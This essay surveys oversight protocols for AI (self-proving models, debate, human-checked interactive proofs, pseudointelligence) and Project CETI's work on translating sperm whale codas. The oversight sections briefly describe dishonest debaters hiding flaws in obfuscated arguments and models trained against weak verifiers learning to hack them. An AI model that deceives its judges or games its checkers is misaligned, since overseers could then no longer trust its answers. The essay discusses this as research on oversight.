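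The method suits tasks where many judgments add up to a verdict with a clear margin. If 80% of 10,000 customer service replies are polite, then changing 1% of the judgments can't change the finding that most are polite. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust in this way, and they haven't tested their protocols experimentally. Their verifier must also have a description of the computation, even if it is too weak to carry out the computation itself, and no such description exists for tasks that no one knows how to do.

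### The case for debate

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. It also depends on lies being harder to construct than to refute. Researchers developing debate have found that this can fail, because a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

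Supporters of debate accept much of this. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to argue from debate that a system is safe. They think debate could solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding a model for the right things, given a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible behaviours. They add that continued training during use could then make the model's own aims good enough for settings where no single error is disastrous. Self-proving models are not designed for this goal, which is much more ambitious than checking one answer.

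Both approaches rely on the computation being insensitive to small errors, but they fail differently when it isn't. The debate protocol that Buhl and colleagues discuss requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities fed into the computation must not change its result much. On an unstable question, the protocol returns no answer. In the single-prover protocol, a verifier that wrongly assumes robustness may accept a false result, because a few wrong answers that the spot-check missed could have decided it. For oversight, I would rather have no answer than a false one, so this counts in favour of debate.

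A newer form of debate, prover–estimator debate, aims to avoid obfuscated arguments. It does not let the players present counterarguments, and AISI lists restoring them as an open problem. It also requires the honest prover to be able to estimate probabilities accurately.

Experiments so far give debate modest support. Hammond and Adam-Day report that in 2024 Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but only slightly better than with no debaters. Kenton and colleagues had not trained their models to debate. When Arnesen and colleagues did, judges became more accurate in debate, but similar training for consultancy did not improve their accuracy.

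### People as verifiers

In proofs with oracles, the human's answers define what is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc in September 2026, instead assumes that a claim is true or false regardless of what the person thinks, and that the person may make mistakes while checking it. The person chooses what to check, the model supplies the details, and each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out.

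One example is a claim that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. Multiplying A by B by hand would be slow and error-prone. Instead, a person can pick a random list r of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times r. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time.

Suppose the person makes a mistake in at most 1% of tests. A wrong product then passes each test with probability at most 51%, and passes five in a row with probability at most 3.5%. A correct product passes all five at least 95% of the time. With ten tests, a wrong product passes them all at most about 0.1% of the time, but a correct product may fail at least one almost 10% of the time. The person therefore has to choose a number of tests that keeps both error rates acceptable.

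Zhang and colleagues prove bounds of this kind that hold even when the model adapts its replies to the conversation. They also show that several small checks can meet both error targets when one large check requiring the same total effort can't. In their matrix example, five small checks are enough. But they assumed how mentally demanding each check would be instead of measuring it.

Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person, so they give no estimate of human error rates. On two sets of hard exam questions, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. A 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, gives some reason for caution. In it, human judges each saw only one step of an argument. They caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual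 steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### Paradise on trust and evaluation

Paradise's lecture connects his work to AI safety mainly through the distinction between trusting a model on average and trusting a particular answer. One slide shows a verifier checking a model's output, with the word "Containment" and a citation of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which argues for AI systems with formal safety guarantees. A reading group on that subject discussed self-proving models with Paradise in October 2024, according to *October Paper Club*, a thread that Dougherty (2024) started. Paradise also lists a project with Yoshua Bengio, Goldwasser and others on a proof system with several provers for an "AI Scientist".

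Paradise is undecided about whether verifiers that are sound only on average are good enough for RLVF. In his slides, he gives an optimistic answer, that soundness on average could be a useful and meaningful notion, and a pessimistic one, that it leads models to hack the verifier.

Paradise's fullest published discussion of evaluation is in an earlier paper, *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023). *Pseudointelligence* argues that calling a model intelligent means little without specifying the evaluator. The idea comes from pseudorandomness. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land. Similarly, a model may convince one evaluator that it has a capability but fail to convince a stronger one.

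Their definition involves an evaluator that questions either the model or a source of correct responses, without knowing which, and then accepts or rejects it. It measures the gap

|Pr[evaluator accepts the model] − Pr[evaluator accepts the correct source]|.

Both the model and the evaluator learn from examples of a capability. The method that trained the model is pseudointelligent, relative to a class of evaluators and a set of capabilities, if the gap the evaluator finds between the model and the capability is very likely to be small for every capability in the set. *On Proofs and Translation* describes this as an interactive proof between a model and a learned evaluator. Pseudointelligence gives less assurance than the soundness of a fixed verifier, because a small gap for one class of evaluators doesn't rule out a large gap for a stronger class.

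Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who spend more on a model should also spend more on evaluating it, for instance on more examples or a more capable evaluator. They also conclude that a model's assessment of itself can't support a claim of intelligence if the evaluator comes directly from the trained model. An evaluator that accepts any answer matching the model's own would accept all of the model's mistakes. Self-evaluation fits their framework only if the evaluator learns from a separate sample of examples.

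They also warn that a pseudointelligent model need not respond ethically or responsibly, and that nobody should use their definition as a "rubber stamp" in place of assessing a model's likely effects before deployment. Paradise does not appear to have made any other public statement on AI risk or governance.

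## Translating animal communication without known translations

A self-proving model needs a precise definition of a correct answer, but nobody can supply even one example of a correct translation of sperm whale clicks into English. Paradise works on this problem with Project CETI, which the marine biologist David Gruber founded to bring together linguists, biologists, roboticists and computer scientists. Paradise is on its Theoretical Analysis team, according to Interspecies Internet's *WhAM* (2026), which announced his April lecture on the project's work.

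Sperm whales communicate in codas, patterned sequences of clicks that last less than two seconds. In the type that biologists call 1+1+3, the whale makes one click, pauses, makes another, pauses again and then makes three in quick succession. Females and their young live in stable social units, and units that share a dialect of codas belong to the same clan. According to *WhAM* (Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2025), there is good evidence that whales learn their dialect from each other and don't inherit it genetically. Codas seem to mark which clan a whale belongs to, but nobody knows what else they convey.

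### Choosing the most plausible translation

Software can already translate between some pairs of human languages without any matched sentences. It relies on people writing about similar things in both languages, so that one simple mapping aligns the statistics of the two. Whales and people share far fewer topics. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber, Kalai and Paradise, 2022; published at NeurIPS 2023) sets out a theory for this harder case.

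Paradise and coauthors define a correct translation by imagining a mermaid who is fluent in both English and whale. A translator's error rate is the share of whale messages that it translates differently from the mermaid. If a message has no English equivalent, she might translate it as "(something about echolocation)". Nobody can measure this error rate, but it is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

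The method needs a set of candidate translators and a prior, which is a model of how plausible any piece of English would be as a translation. For messages x₁ to xₘ and a prior ρ, it picks the translator f that gives the largest value of

ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)).

A language model could serve as the prior if its prompt described how the animals live. Goldwasser and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two imagined translations, one in which the speaker had just returned from the reef and one in which the speaker had returned from the ocean basin. GPT-3 gave both openings about the same probability. When each text continued with a remark that there had been many sea turtles at the reef, the one that began with the reef became about 10,000 times more probable than the other. A translator could avoid the contradiction by always writing "basin" for "reef", but this would place the turtles in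 deep water, and the text would still be about 1,000 times less probable than the correct one.

The paper's simplest example uses two short lists of sentences about which animals eat which:

- English: sharks eat salmon; salmon eat herring; sharks eat sharks; herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans).
- Welsh: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*; *bwytaodd eog bennog*; *bwytaodd siarc eog*.

*Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" does in every English one. *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does the same, so *siarc* means shark. *Eog* is the only other animal that shares a sentence with *siarc*, so it means salmon, which leaves herring for *bennog*. Of the 24 ways to match three Welsh animals with four English ones, only this one turns every Welsh sentence into a sentence on the English list. Without the Welsh sentence about sharks eating sharks,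 *siarc*, *eog* and *bennog* could also mean salmon, herring and mysidacea.

### How much common ground a translator needs

Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this example to random knowledge graphs, in which points stand for things such as animals and links stand for facts about them. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, the chosen translator has an error rate of at most

O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) ).

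- n is the number of things in the English graph.
- r is the number of things in the whale graph, which correspond to an unknown selection of the English ones.
- d is the average number of links per thing, a rough measure of how complex the language is.
- α is the agreement between the two graphs, from 0 (unrelated facts) to 1 (the same facts).
- m is the number of whale sentences the learner has.
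- O means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

The second term shrinks as recordings accumulate, halving when the number of sentences quadruples. The first term doesn't depend on m. It covers ambiguities like the two readings of the food chain, which no amount of repetition would resolve. More facts about each thing resolve them, so a larger d reduces this term. If the agreement α halves, quadrupling the number of links per thing keeps the first term the same. More complex languages therefore need less common ground, which is the paper's main result.

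A second model drops the assumption that messages have internal structure. It assumes instead that the laws of nature make some texts nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sometimes turn a real message into nonsense, and the prior rules that translator out. Suppose that 10% of possible texts are nonsense and a translator gets 10% of messages wrong. About one message in 100 then comes out as nonsense, and the chance that none of 1,000 messages does so is less than one in 20,000. But if there are millions of candidate translators, some bad ones will produce no nonsense by chance. The error bound is therefore proportional to the number of bits needed to describe a translator, divided by the product of the fraction of texts that are nonsense and the number of messages. More recordings stop helping once the learner has heard everything the animals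 say, so a translator must be simple compared with the language it translates.

In both models, the amount of data required grows in much the same way as it would if the learner had correct translations to study. That is encouraging for a project that can only collect recordings, but the theorems have large gaps:

- **Size.** With the constants restored, the knowledge-graph bound is very loose. Even with perfect agreement, the whale graph would need more than 40,000 things before the theorem guaranteed an error rate below 10%.
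- **Candidates.** The mermaid's translator has to be among the candidates, and the prior must never treat a true translation as impossible.
- **Computation.** The theorems show that the data would single out a good translator, but they ignore how long it would take to find. Nine things in one language and ten in the other already allow 3.6 million candidates.

The paper's experiments use only synthetic languages, with no animal data. Some test the knowledge-graph model, and others test the second model on a language of 100,000 texts. In the knowledge-graph experiments, the best-scoring translator became more accurate as the source language grew, which agrees with the theory.

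Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, studied a case closer to a real unknown language. They trained pairs of AI agents to play a game in which one agent sees a picture and sends six symbols, and the other has to pick that picture out of ten. The agents succeeded 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the pictures were. The researchers then trained a translation system on the agents' messages and on English picture captions, without telling it which messages matched which captions. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The translations scored between 6 and 9, compared with 0.07 for random messages. The translations usually named the main object in the picture but missed the details.

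This shows that some meaning can be recovered without matched examples in favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable because the English captions described the same collection of pictures that the agents saw. No collection of English text describes a whale's life in the same way. The results don't clearly confirm that complexity helps, since the game with the most varied and least predictable messages had the lowest BLEU score. But this doesn't contradict the theorem, because variety of symbols isn't the same as d.

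### Testing a translator by scrambling its output

Goldwasser and colleagues noticed that two beings could converse through an incorrect translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that a translation is correct, particularly now that language models can write fluently about anything.

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a test that needs no correct translations and no contact with the animals:

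1. Divide a recorded exchange into turns, one for each time an animal vocalises.
2. Translate each turn separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Ask a judge whether the translated turns make more sense in their true order or in a scrambled one.

The score is the share of comparisons in which the true order is rated higher, so guessing gives 0.5. A translator that invents its output can produce fluent turns, but it can't make them fit together because it translates each one separately.

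An article in Santali, a language of India, shows the difference. It describes a disused railway line in Patna. When GPT-4 translated the whole article at once, it produced a fluent essay about the Sarna religion. When it translated one paragraph at a time, the results were about a famine, the International Day of the Disappeared, dreams and a constitutional reform. When GPT-5 translated one paragraph at a time, every paragraph was about the railway or its surroundings.

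Paradise and colleagues checked whether the test tracks translation quality by using articles that also have English versions. Fifteen OpenAI models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little text online. GPT-5 then compared the true order of the paragraphs with ten scrambled ones. On ordinary English articles, it had picked the true order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English version.

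The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 invented for alien species, including one whose speakers can reverse their sense of time. The table gives the correlation between the shuffle score and the score against the English version, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Texts | Averages for each translator | Averages for each language |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.96 | 0.86 |
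| Invented languages | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The correlation was only 0.54 for single articles, so the test is much better at ranking translators over many texts than at judging one translation. Even the ranking was fairly easy here, because the models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, differed greatly in ability. The invented languages are also less alien than they look, because every translator received a full description of the language and its speakers. Each description was at least 67,000 characters long, and nobody has one like it for sperm whales.

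The test can underrate a correct translation or overrate a false one. Some animals may only repeat calls that mean "I'm here, where are you?", and a perfect translation of those would score about 0.5 because their order doesn't matter. As an example of the opposite error, Paradise and colleagues imagine messages that begin with increasing numbers, where a translator that got only the numbers right could earn a perfect score. They expect that anyone reading the output would notice, but subtler cases are easy to construct. If whales open and close an exchange with distinctive codas, a translator could render these as "hello" and "goodbye", invent everything in between and still beat chance. Consistently swapping one kind of prey for another would probably not lower a translator's score.

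The paper considers training translators to score well on the shuffle test. Because the test has no soundness guarantee, this training would carry the same risk as training against any other weak checker.

### Listening instead of experimenting

Researchers usually test ideas about animal calls by playing sounds to the animals and watching what they do. Paradise and colleagues argue that researchers may not need to do this in the early stages. Their analysis is generous to experiments, since it allows each one to supply about one bit of information about the best translator, as in a perfect game of twenty questions. If a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, researchers could replace each experiment with 600 recordings for a quarter of the budget. When the number of experiments replaced is large, the translator learned from recordings would have an average loss at most about 0.05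 worse than one learned from the experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

But the loss in this theorem is whatever measure the researchers choose, such as the shuffle score. The theorem shows that recordings are enough to do well on that measure, but not that doing well on it means translating correctly. The paper also lists cases where experiments may still be needed, including fine distinctions in meaning and predicting what an animal would do in a situation nobody has recorded.

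### WhAM, a model of how codas sound

Project CETI has built WhAM, the Whale Acoustics Model, which turns any sound into something like a coda. In *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*, Fishman describes Paradise demonstrating it in a hotel lobby during NeurIPS. She snapped her fingers into his laptop's microphone, and WhAM returned a coda and a guess at the clicks that might follow. The clicks carried no meaning. WhAM translates only in the sense that it changes the style of a sound, and Project CETI has not built a translator from whale to English.

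WhAM started as VampNet, a model trained on 797,000 music tracks. Two of WhAM's authors, Hugo Flores García and Bryan Pardo, had developed VampNet with other researchers. It converts audio into a grid of tokens, hides some of them and learns to fill them in. Paradise and colleagues continued the training on recordings of many animals, then on about 10,000 codas, only six hours of audio. To generate a coda, WhAM hides most of the tokens of an input sound and fills them in using what it learned from whale recordings.

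The researchers first measured the results with Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares two collections of sounds using features extracted by another neural network. They scaled it to run from 0 to 1. Two separate sets of real codas were 0.21 apart, so they treated anything below 0.21 as indistinguishable from real codas by this measure. WhAM brought sounds from all 12 of the other marine mammals they tried closer to real codas, and it brought four of them, as well as digital beeps, below 0.21. However, the researchers tuned WhAM's settings by hand for each species. They also placed real codas before the beeps during generation to give WhAM a realistic rhythm, then cut those codas off, so the beep result doesn't show that WhAM can produce a convincing coda from beeps alone.

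Five experts with 3 to 20 years of experience heard 30 pairs of codas, one real and one synthetic, and identified the synthetic one 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they could also see spectrograms, which plot a sound's frequencies over time, they reached 83%. One expert improved from 66% to 93%, and another fell from 83% to 66%.

In a separate task with single clips, the experts identified 75% of the codas that WhAM had made from walrus sounds as synthetic, but they also labelled 36% of the real codas as synthetic. They generally thought that WhAM got the rhythm right. The faults they noted included wavering background noise, sudden changes in loudness and clicks that resembled echolocation, the sonar that whales use for hunting. The comment about echolocation led the team to discover that the training recordings contained some.

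Paradise and colleagues also tested whether WhAM's internal representations are useful for sorting real codas. They trained a small classifier on top of WhAM and another on top of AVES, a model designed to analyse animal sounds. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Task | WhAM | AVES | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a coda in this clip? | 91.3% | 92.8% | 60.9% |
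| Which rhythm does it have? | 87.4% | 90.4% | 60.9% |
| Which social unit made it? | 70.5% | 92.0% | 35.1% |
| Which vowel-like pattern does it have? | 85.2% | 91.8% | 66.3% |

AVES did better than WhAM on every task, and by more than 20 percentage points on social units. The whale recordings made WhAM's output sound more like codas, but they may have done little to help it tell codas apart. When the researchers skipped the training on animal sounds and used the original music model, accuracy hardly changed on most tasks.

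A follow-up from Tufts University adds to this doubt. In *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda*, Quintanilha, Virnelli and Zhang (2026) tested several models on 1,383 codas from three social units, scoring them from 0 to 1 and giving rare categories the same weight as common ones. WhAM nearly matched AVES at recognising social units, with 0.906 against 0.910. At recognising 22 types of coda it scored 0.258, while a simple classifier that used only the measured gaps between clicks scored 0.987. Biologists define the types largely by those gaps, so the simple classifier had a big advantage, but WhAM evidently doesn't make the timing easy to extract.

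When Quintanilha and colleagues tested the models on codas recorded on different dates from those used to train the classifiers, WhAM's score for social units fell from 0.906 to 0.667, and AVES's fell to 0.700. Some units appear mostly in certain years, so a classifier may partly be recognising the equipment or the background noise of a particular day. The study doesn't prove this, but it makes high scores on randomly mixed recordings less impressive.

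### Doubts about decoding and the risks of playback

Some biologists doubt that anyone will ever talk with animals in the way people imagine. In *Talking to animals as people fantasize*, Ynetnews reports that Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University propose a "Dolittle Test" for whether people have understood an animal's communication. They point out that AI models can generate animal calls without the context that gives the calls meaning. They also think that controlled experiments must measure how the animals respond, and that animals communicate only about very specific matters.

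The last objection is the most serious for Paradise's approach, because both the theory and the shuffle test work only if the animals' communication is complex enough, and neither shows that it is. Other Project CETI researchers have found structure in codas that could support complexity, including combinations of rhythm and tempo and patterns they compare to vowels. Fishman calls the vowel comparison controversial, and a signal can have structure without carrying much meaning. Paradise accepts that what whales communicate may not be relatable to humans, but says that "in the end they still deserve empathy".

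Researchers can't learn from passive recordings what a call causes another animal to do, but playing calls to find out can do harm. Sperm whales have broken off feeding and resting dives after hearing recordings of killer whales, and song sparrows that repeatedly heard recordings of predators raised about 40% fewer young. Whales have also gone silent, swum away or charged research boats. Synthetic codas add another risk because researchers wouldn't know what they were telling the whales. In the WhAM paper, Paradise and colleagues strongly advise against playing them to whales until people understand codas better.

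Project CETI's scientists hope that a better version of WhAM could eventually replace the whales in some of these experiments. Researchers would play a call to the model and study the sounds it generates in response. But WhAM was trained only on audio, so it could at most predict which sounds might come next, not whether a whale would dive, flee or stop feeding. Researchers would still have to check its predictions against real whales.
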